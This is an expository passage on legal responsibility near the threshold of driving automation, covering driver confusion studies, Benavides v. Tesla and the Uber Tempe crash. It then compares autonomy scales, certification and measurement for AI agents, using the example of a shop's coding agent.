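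*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) reports an average score of 2.77 out of 5. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the five options would average 2.5. People did best at the extremes, where either the human or the car does nearly everything, and worse in the middle, where legislators most often draw the line. The participants were in their early sixties on average and found the survey through university websites, so they may not represent all drivers.

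The simpler wording raised scores for some categories and lowered them for others. The lowest scores were for a car that drives itself in limited conditions, such as on motorways. The researchers' versions of this category scored between 1.35 and 1.62, and SAE's wording did significantly better. The correct answer was "none of these", so everyone who got it wrong thought the driver was responsible for a task that belonged to the car. Some may have been thinking of the rest of the journey. A driver who makes this mistake on the road will be more careful than she needs to be, which is safer than assuming the car is handling a task that is hers.

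Seppelt and colleagues concluded that the public might need only two categories, "driving" and "riding". "Riding" covers cars designed to operate without a driver present. A motorway feature that may ask the user to take over would count as "driving", even though British law would let its user read her email. The distinction people find easiest may therefore differ from the legal threshold.

A later survey by the research company J.D. Power, working with an MIT consortium and an education group, asked drivers to choose the best of seven definitions of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". Those who thought they knew most about the technology did worse. But Koopman objected in Streetsblog USA that the question was confused. It used "self-driving", a term SAE advises against, and one of the two answers marked as correct described Level 4, which SAE says it is wrong to call "fully automated".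 The scores are therefore weak evidence about drivers, although the flawed question suggests that the terms confuse even specialist organisations.

Product names can add to the confusion. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving them the names but not the makes of car. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Some drivers probably recognised Tesla's product, so their answers may reflect its reputation as well as its name.

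Experience does not reliably correct these beliefs. In 2022, the Institute surveyed regular users of three such systems, all of which required supervision. It found that 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, as were 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Some of these drivers may have known the rule and ignored it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which new users of Level 2 systems became less uneasy about not watching closely and did other things more often over time, which looks more like complacency than confusion.

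Most of the Dutch assessors, by contrast, kept checking the mirrors and looking for hazards even though they were allowed to stop watching the road. One said this was a professional habit, and another doubted that ordinary drivers would check as often. The researchers had also asked them to describe their thoughts aloud, which probably kept them alert.

### What a sharp switch assumes

An autonomy threshold based on driving mode depends on the person in the driving seat knowing which mode the car is in and being able to act on it. Neither can be safely assumed during a handover, when British law would end that person's immunity from prosecution.

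The woman's car prompts her at 60 seconds to take over and gives her until 70. If she responds as quickly as the average person in the experiments, she will take the wheel before 63 seconds and become the driver. If she then changes lane and hits a motorcycle she hadn't noticed, the mistake is hers. If she had spent another six seconds looking around before touching the controls, she would have kept her immunity and might have seen the motorcycle.

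The law therefore gives her a reason to wait, but an alarm encourages her to act at once. One of the Dutch assessors reached for the buttons when the screen turned red, said afterwards that "It actually happened by itself", and admitted to perhaps not being ready. Participants in the British simulators interpreted the instruction to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe" in very different ways.

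Mode confusion can also leave a person with no protection. Another assessor pressed the buttons while the screen was changing, and the system did not seem to react. If the woman made the same mistake when switching on her self-driving feature, she might start reading while only the driver assistance was on. The car would keep steering, so she might not notice. She would not have the British immunity, even if she sincerely believed the self-driving feature was on.

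She could still argue that the display would have misled any careful driver. A court applying a standard such as reasonable care can consider that argument, but a court applying a rule that depends only on the mode cannot. Because such a rule is clear-cut, it lets an informed driver relax but is harsh on a confused one.

### What reduces the confusion

The simplest remedy is to have fewer modes. Sarter and Woods recommended this for aircraft, while recognising that customers often want more. A carmaker could, for example, avoid selling a hands-free feature that needs supervision in the same car as one that does not. That would remove the pair of modes the woman is most likely to confuse, though some buyers would lose a feature they liked.

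In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, people took over from the automation about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request used sound or vibration than when it was only visual, although this comparison rests on five or fewer experiments. Lights at the edge of the driver's vision that showed what the automation was doing made almost no difference to takeover times. They might still help the driver know which mode the car is in before a handover, but those experiments did not measure that. Lights on the outside of the car can show a police officer that it is driving itself, but the person inside cannot see them.

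Limiting what people do while the car drives may help more. Using a handheld device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover times, while a hands-free visual task added only about 0.3 seconds. UN Regulation 157 also requires the car's own screen to stop showing films or email as soon as the car signals the driver to take over, but the car may not be able to do the same with the driver's phone. These differences support the British decision to allow email on some built-in screens while keeping the ban on handheld phones, though the ban will help only if people obey it.

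Driver-monitoring cameras mainly address complacency. They can detect when a driver looks away, which Liang and colleagues describe as a strong predictor of a slow response, although poor light or an obstructed view can prevent detection. If she must supervise the car, the camera can trigger a warning. If she is allowed to look away, the car could use the same information to request a takeover earlier. But a camera cannot detect whether a driver who is looking straight ahead knows that she is the one driving.

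Restrictions on marketing are meant to prevent the confusion earlier. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the British government reserve certain terms for authorised cars and makes it an offence to use them to promote other cars to the public. The American survey of product names suggests that this could remove some false beliefs. The effect may be limited, though, because people in the AgeLab study scored poorly even when they had a description in front of them.

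Giving drivers longer to take over is the most direct response to the evidence on attention, but it has drawbacks. Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers more time than they need improves results up to a point, but too much time worsens them, partly because people treat an early request as a false alarm. The best length also depends on the person. In one study that Liang and colleagues cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. A driver who has been asleep may need a different procedure. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* tested one in a simulator, where the car raised the reclined seat, sounded a tone and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds.

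The review itself proposes an adaptive handover, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need to take over in this traffic and adds a safety margin. That may suit drivers better than a fixed 10 seconds, but it would make the legal line harder to see. If the woman had 12 seconds yesterday and has 8 today, she cannot learn from experience when her immunity will end. The car would have to show her a countdown and keep a record of it for any later trial.

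## Who has been held responsible for crashes near the line?

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the most important trial so far about a crash near the usual legal threshold, and records from the car were central to it. The car had a Level 2 system, so the driver was responsible for watching the road, and he admitted that he wasn't. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida still assigned Tesla a third of the blame.

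### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined lane centring with cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead. Its speed was limited to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

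The agreed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) weigh against McGee, the driver. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that the car would not stop for signs and that he had to drive safely even with Autopilot on. Neither side disputed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds before it happened.

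Other facts were unfavorable to Tesla. Its manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on an unlit rural road with a stop sign at the end. In three months of ownership he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and continue with Autopilot on. Tesla's records showed this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. On the last drive he was one chime away from another strikeout. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it neither warned him nor braked.

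McGee also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, so he misunderstood what the car would do even though he knew his legal duty. The victims' expert Mary Cummings blamed complacency and confusion about Autopilot, though she conceded she had no study showing that the name confused people. Tesla had commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

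### Why his admission did not end the case

Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule before trial that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. She refused, because in Florida an injury can have several legal causes as long as each one is substantial.

Florida also has two tests for a defective design, and neither depends on whether the user behaved well. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. A maker can easily foresee that some drivers will be distracted. Under the second, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had led McGee to rely on it too much, partly because the system worked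 on roads it was not designed for.

Both sides accepted that Autopilot was a Level 2 system and that the driver must supervise such a system. Bloom treated this as evidence of McGee's fault, but whether Tesla had designed the feature safely was a separate question.

The jury found that the car had a defective design and inadequate warnings, and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, put the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Tesla's share for each claim, and the remaining figures can be calculated from those.

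| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59m | $19.5m |
| Angulo | $70m | $23.1m |
| All compensation | $129m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages | | $200m |
| Total against Tesla | | $242.6m |

McGee's share came to about $86 million. He had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so the victims cannot collect McGee's share from Tesla. Fortune (2025) reported that their lawyers had offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million and that the company refused.

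It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. A driver who sued and was found 67% at fault would recover nothing in most states, because they bar claimants who are too much at fault. In California, which has no such bar, he would recover a third of his loss. Comparative fault can therefore have a sharp cutoff, which in much of the United States protects the maker of a Level 2 system from its customers' claims more than the Level 2 classification does.

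### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The court appears not to have ruled yet.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several trade associations joined, makes the fullest case against liability. The victims had argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that none of this was customary in 2019, that Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. It warns that if adding one safety feature makes a company liable for omitting others, companies will add fewer.

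Tesla's argument about braking is good, because a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing and be hit from behind. Its other two arguments are weaker, because General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017 with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways, so both features were feasible, if rare. Tesla's argument about causation is stronger. The victims' own experts accepted that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and people without Autopilot also run that stop sign.

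The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In another fatal Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court refused in 2025 to let the claimant seek punitive damages.

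The effect of that limit on punitive damages depends on which figure the court triples. Tripling Tesla's own share would set the limit at about $128 million and cut the total Tesla owes to $170 million, while tripling the victims' full loss would set it at $387 million, too high to reduce the award. Even if Tesla paid no punitive damages, it would still owe $42.6 million for a crash in which the driver had the duty to watch the road.

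### Juries that sided with Tesla

Tesla won the two best-known earlier trials, both in California in 2023. In the first, Justine Hsu said Autopilot had steered her Model S into the central divider of a city street, injuring her face. She sued for negligence, fraud and breach of contract (Nayak and Schneider, Bloomberg, 2023), and a Los Angeles jury found Tesla not at fault. According to CarExpert, jurors told Reuters they blamed driver distraction and that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself.

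The second trial concerned Micah Lee, who died when his car left the road. The claimants' lawyer argued that the system had malfunctioned and ordered the steering wheel to turn too far. Tesla called the crash "classic human error", and Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla's lawyers showed testimony that Lee had been drinking earlier in the evening. The jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect. Elon Musk later suggested that Autopilot had not been on, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

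These verdicts conflict with *Benavides* less than they seem to. The jury in Lee's case had to decide whether the car had malfunctioned. The *Benavides* jury could find Tesla liable even if Autopilot had worked as intended, because the plaintiffs claimed that its design encouraged drivers to stop watching the road. The outcome in Hsu's case comes closer to making the driver's duty a complete defense, but jurors' remarks to a reporter do not bind later courts, and Hsu, the plaintiff, was the driver.

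A claimant also needs expert evidence of a defect. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a driver's claim that a faulty touchscreen had made her lose control of her Tesla, because she offered none (Insurance Journal, *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident*, 2026). The case did not involve driver assistance, but anyone who has to prove that driving software was defective faces the same difficulty.

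Other disputes end without a ruling. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X, with Autopilot on, left its lane in Mountain View, California, and sped up into a damaged highway barrier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal liability, found that the car had detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash and that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. It also criticised how Tesla monitored drivers. In a statement quoted in Communications of the ACM, Tesla said that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention, and that legal liability requires a "broken promise". Tesla settled with his family for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, just before trial, so no court decided whether his inattention would have excused the company or how much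 of the blame each deserved.

### The moral crumple zone

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car happened five days before Huang's crash, and only the human operator was held legally responsible. One of Uber's cars hit Elaine Herzberg at night as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber described the system as Level 4, but it was a prototype, and Rafaela Vasquez was sitting at the wheel to intervene if it failed.

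According to the NTSB, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not predict her path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back hard braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Vasquez, who had been looking down towards a phone, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

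The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers as contributing factors. The county attorney found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of her death.

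The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she described how people blame the nearest human for the failure of an automated system over which that human had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

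Elish's description only partly fits the Uber case. Vasquez's whole job was to watch the road, and if she had, she could probably have stopped in time. She therefore had more control than Elish's idea suggests. The description fits better with what happened to Uber, which faced no criminal charge even though it had designed the software, disabled a safeguard and put one person alone in the car for a task that people do badly.

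William Widen and Philip Koopman compare her case with that of a Tesla owner who pleaded no contest over two deaths in a crash with Autopilot on. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), they observe that Autopilot was officially a Level 2 system and hers a Level 4, but that prosecutors treated both humans as ultimately responsible. Neither went to jail. Both cases ended in pleas, so no court decided how far a defendant can rely on the evidence that people supervise automation badly.

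In *Benavides*, the civil courts spread the blame more widely. A civil jury can divide a loss, while a criminal court must decide whether each defendant is guilty, and prosecutors had charged only the human. A moral crumple zone is therefore more likely in criminal law than in a claim for compensation, at least when the victim can afford to sue the manufacturer.

### The last second before impact

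A threshold based on mode depends on reliably knowing who was driving, which can change just before a crash. In *Benavides*, Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 62 mph and had about 46 metres to go. A message appeared on the screen, but no cause was recorded. A rule based only on the moment of impact would have treated the car as having no automation on.

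In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the first impact. A system may shut down because it has met a situation it cannot handle, which is also when a crash is most likely, so the timing does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to shut off to avoid blame.

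Crash statistics account for these shutdowns by including crashes that happen soon after the automation turns off. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla's safety statistics count a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on at any time in the last five seconds. Both methods would include McGee's crash, but only NHTSA's would include a crash that happened ten seconds after the driver switched Autopilot off.

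Neither window would work well as a rule for liability. Someone who takes over calmly, drives for 25 seconds, then runs a red light and crashes has made her own mistake, although NHTSA would still want a report. Five seconds is too short for a driver who needs eight to understand the hopeless position the car has put her in. The windows identify crashes worth investigating, but investigators still have to work out what caused each one.

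Determining who was responsible for a crash requires data, which the manufacturer often holds. Tesla's cars assemble a "snapshot" of a crash, from which the company can produce a video of what the car detected and what it was trying to do. In *Benavides*, the victims began asking for this data in May 2023, but Tesla said it had never received the complete snapshot. The victims obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024, and their experts recovered the snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla had possessed it "all along", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

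Tesla called this a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. The victims said it was deliberate and asked Bloom to enter judgment for them or treat the alleged defect as proved. She granted their motion only in part and left the question of the defect to the jury. Electrek (2025), in an account very critical of Tesla, says the car uploaded the data within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy.

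McGee admitted looking down and could not describe what he had not seen, so without the logs the jury would have had much less evidence about what the car did. The victims said the logs would show that its radar detected the parked Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact. One lawyer now advises Tesla owners to tell their insurer not to dispose of a wrecked car until someone has established what happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

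Even Tesla's crash records are incomplete. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its Autopilot inquiry, which it closed in April 2024. It found that Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. The agency also concluded that Autopilot's controls had not done enough to keep drivers attentive, and the victims in *Benavides* used that finding against Tesla.

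### Level 3 in court

No court appears to have decided a case about a crash in which an ordinary customer had a Level 3 system engaged. Very few such cars have been sold, and a manufacturer that has told its customers they may look away has good reason to settle. The cases above therefore all involve systems below the usual line, except the one about Uber's prototype, whose test driver had to supervise it as if it were a Level 2 car.

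A system's position below the line has not protected its manufacturer from liability. In *Benavides*, the driver's duty to supervise reduced Tesla's share of the compensation by two-thirds but did not end its liability. Tesla's victories in California are consistent with this, since those juries found no fault or no defect and did not hold that a Level 2 label excuses a bad design. However, *Benavides* is weak authority because it is a single federal verdict under appeal, and other states may apply their product liability law differently.

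Widen and Koopman argue that a Level 3 label would not necessarily protect the user, because a manufacturer's description of its system does not bind a criminal court. Unless a statute says otherwise, a court could convict the user for a failure of the automation. They add that no American state had adopted the ten-second grace period in the international rules, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for a crash three seconds after a request to take over.

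Legislators can change this in either direction. A Florida bill, SB 1616, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances, but it died in committee in March 2026. A law making the manufacturer responsible at Level 3 would not by itself remove claims like the one against Tesla. To make manufacturers' liability begin at Level 3, a legislature would also have to bar such claims by people like Angulo, who was standing beside a parked car and had no say in how automated the approaching car was.

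## How have autonomy levels for AI agents been defined?

There are several autonomy scales for AI agents, and they measure different things, whereas legislators who wanted levels for driving could borrow a single engineering scale. The word "agent" also has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI's covers systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic's covers systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools.

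Sheridan and Verplank's original scale of automation, devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, had ten levels, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to grade the risks of agents they build for themselves. Most scales for AI agents have five or six.

An AI agent's autonomy level depends on which scale is used. For example, the owner of an online shop might ask a coding agent to repair her checkout page. The agent plans the repair, edits any file in the website's folder, and writes and runs new code to test its work, all without asking her. It asks only before it publishes the new page.

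### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Each of its five levels corresponds to a different role for the user.

| Level and user's role | Who does the work | Control the user must have | The checkout repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operator | User plans; agent helps on request | Agent acts only when she invokes it or approves | She finds the fault and asks for suggested code |
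| 2: collaborator | Both plan and work | Either can hand work to the other | She rewrites the text while the agent repairs the payment form |
| 3: consultant | Agent does most of it, and asks for her knowledge and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback | Agent asks which payment methods her customers prefer |
| 4: approver | Agent does it, and involves her only for approvals or when it is stuck | Approval of consequential actions | Agent repairs the page and asks before publishing |
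| 5: observer | Agent does everything | Emergency off switch | Agent repairs and publishes the page while she reads the log |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice by the developer, separate from the agent's capabilities. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

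The user in this scheme is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. If the shop owner's AI business assistant gave the coding agent its task, the "approver" would be software. A law that used these levels to identify a responsible human would have to exclude such cases or trace the request back to a person.

### The range of tasks done without oversight

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted their autonomy scale from SAE's driving levels. It has six grades, based on how much the system does without its principal, meaning the person or system in charge of it:

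- **A.0:** The system depends entirely on the principal.
- **A.1:** It automates a single task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- **A.2:** It automates a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control.
- **A.3:** It performs most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions.
- **A.4:** It performs all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances are absent.
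- **A.5:** It performs all tasks without oversight or control.

These levels only loosely resemble the SAE levels for driving. The user of an SAE Level 3 car makes no driving decisions unless the car prompts her to take over, whereas the principal at A.3 makes all the critical decisions. Applying the legal consequences of Level 3 to A.3 would therefore excuse a principal who had kept those decisions for herself.

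Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade three other properties: how much an agent can affect its surroundings, how complicated its goals are, and how many kinds of task it can do. An AI financial adviser that recommends trades has far less effect than one that makes them, even if both work without supervision. The grade for effect depends on both the agent's power and its kind of environment. A weak agent that can move physical objects gets the same grade, E.3, as a stronger one that can affect the real world only through people.

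The shop's coding agent is hard to place on that second scale, which covers three kinds of environment: simulated ones, ones where people carry out the agent's suggestions, and physical ones. A live website is neither simulated nor physical, and once the new page is up, it takes customers' money without anyone carrying out the agent's suggestions. Many of the harms that agents cause will probably occur in environments like this, which the scale leaves out.

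### Control over the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, grades autonomy by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model determines. At the lowest of its five levels, the program prints the model's answer, which has no other effect. A "router" chooses between two paths that a programmer has written. At the "tool call" level, the model chooses a tool and the inputs to give it. A "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and when to stop. At the top, a "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

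The coding agent reaches the top level because it writes and runs its own tests, even though it asks before publishing. In their text, however, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that can change only one folder and needs permission to publish might not meet that definition. The broader definition would cover most coding agents, so a law based on this scale would have to specify which definition applies.

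*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks systems on six levels by the rights they can exercise with no human involved at the moment of action. Systems at every level can read data and draw inferences from it. The third level adds the right to use tools, the fourth adds the right to take actions, and the fifth adds the right to delegate work to other agents. The coding agent is at the fourth level while it works alone. It would rise to the fifth if it asked a second agent to check the spelling on the page, although the danger to the shop would barely change.

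### Capability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) grade each AI agent at the oil company ExxonMobil twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company lets it do. The two grades can differ, just as an employee may be able to sign a contract but still need her manager's approval.

| Level | What the agent can do | What the organisation permits |
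|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results | One limited task each time a person calls on it |
| 2 | Reason and give advice | Advice only, with people taking every action |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that a person has defined | Action under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse it or another safeguard |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursuit of a goal without supervision of each step, even if some actions are irreversible |
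| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Action within policies that people set in advance |

An agent's permission level cannot exceed its capability level. Reviewers lower the permission until they find the risk acceptable, and if even the lowest level is too risky, the agent needs a redesign. In both of the company's worked examples, the agent's permission is one level below its capability. The first agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work alone, but a person supervises it because a bad repair might corrupt other systems. The second agent only advises oilfield engineers, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

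Zheng and colleagues regard saving code to a source-control repository, which keeps earlier versions, as reversible. Publishing to a live website is less clear, because undoing the action may not undo its harm. The shop owner could restore the old checkout page in a minute, but she couldn't recall card details that the new page had already leaked.

Singapore's government also separates what an agent can reach from how freely it decides. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, uses "action-space" for the tools and permissions an agent has, and "autonomy" for its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely people are involved. The authority adapted Feng and colleagues' five roles into four degrees of involvement:

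- A human approves every action.
- Human and agent work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment.
- The agent needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
- The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

These degrees help a business decide which precautions to take, but none of them moves legal responsibility to the developer. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with the framework is voluntary, and organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In May 2026, six security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice on adopting agents. The announcement by CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, lists "accountability gaps"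 among the risks that agents' autonomy and connections to other systems can create.

### One agent, seven answers

| What the scale measures | The coding agent's level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| User's role | 4 of 5, approver | It asks only before a consequential step |
| Tasks done without oversight | A.3, on a scale from A.0 to A.5 | The owner makes the critical decision |
| Control over the program | 5 of 5, fully autonomous | It writes and runs new code |
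| Rights exercised without a human | 4 of 6 | It takes actions but does not delegate |
| Capability | 4 of 5 | It can plan and finish the work from a goal |
| Permission | 3 of 5 | Its edits are reversible and publishing needs approval |
| Human involvement in Singapore's framework | Second or third of four | Publishing may be a "significant" or a "critical" step |

If a law moved responsibility to the developer at "level 4", the agent would reach that level on the scales for the user's role and for capability, but not on those for oversight or permission. Interface's proposal to tie liability to autonomy would also require choosing what to measure.

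Two people could also disagree while using the same scale. Feng and colleagues placed GitHub's Copilot agent at the consultant level and Devin, another coding agent, at the approver level, based on the versions available in June 2025. The shop's agent would move down to the consultant level if it asked the owner about her preferences as it worked. She can also edit the files herself at any time, which is a feature of the collaborator level.

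The scales disagree because they measure different things. If the owner had to approve every edit, her role would change from approver to operator, but the agent would remain "fully autonomous" because it would still write and run code. If the agent could no longer run code, it would drop to "multi-step agent", but her role would stay the same. A better model might make the agent more capable without changing her role or its classification.

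Feng and colleagues' scale has no level for an owner who lets an agent publish pages without asking but can interrupt and redirect it at any time. She isn't an approver, because the agent publishes without her approval, and she isn't an observer, because an observer can intervene only by switching the agent off. Many experienced users work roughly this way.

Each measure relates to a different reason for holding someone responsible. The user's role affects whether she had a chance to stop the mistake, and control over the program affects how well the developer could have predicted it. Permission reflects a decision by the business that deployed the agent. Combining the measures into a single number would hide which reason applied.

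### Certifying a level

SAE lets the carmaker assign the level, with the problems already described. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The body could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company.

To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifying body would then run private tests. If the results supported the case, it would issue the certificate, which other developers and agents could read. If not, the developer would have to change the agent or the argument. The developer would need to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment, though the body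 could handle minor updates more quickly.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent with a person, or another AI system, on standby to help. The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a series of tasks without help. If the agent passes, it is at the observer level. If it fails, the tester lets the helper give approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed to pass.

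That method is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is separate from capability. Suppose two agents never consult anyone, and one completes 85% of the tasks while the other completes 60%. With a pass mark of 80%, the first is rated at the observer level and the second gets a lower level or none. Yet the second agent acts just as independently and makes more mistakes. If a law moved liability to the developer only at the observer level, this test would leave users responsible for the less reliable agent.

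A certificate for the highest level is also weak evidence of how a particular customer used the agent. If the product has a setting that turns off all approvals, its certificate has to allow for that setting, even for a customer who checks everything. Separate certificates for each setting would be more informative, but a court would still have to find out which setting was on.

### Scoring the code

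In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to assess agents' autonomy by reading their code, because testing an agent takes time and can be dangerous if it has real powers. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and scored five features as low, middle or high in autonomy. Two features concern the agent's possible impact: the actions it can take and the environment it can reach. The other three concern oversight: how the program organises the agents' work, when the agents consult a human, and how easily people can see what the agents are doing.

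Some of this information is easy to find. AutoGen has a setting that determines whether an agent always asks for human input, asks only about when to stop, or never asks. To assess the environment, a reviewer can check whether the agent runs inside a container, which prevents it from directly altering the host computer.

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest score for actions, generally because they could run any code, and seven got the highest score for working without human input. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well about human input (0.65) but much less about what actions an application could take (0.30), partly because programmers could add their own tools to the framework. If experts reading the same code disagree about what an agent can do, opposing experts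 in a lawsuit would probably disagree more.

A reviewer also learns little about the quality of oversight from reading the code. In some applications, one agent consulted the user while others worked without her. Cihon and colleagues were unsure whether an agent that needs approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click. In the shop's case, a reviewer could find the line of code that requires the owner's permission to publish, but could not tell whether she understands what she is approving. The method also requires access to the code, which a company may not want to give.

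### Observing real use

AI laboratories have the best data on how people use agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that customers had built on its models. It measured how long each Claude Code "turn" lasted. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

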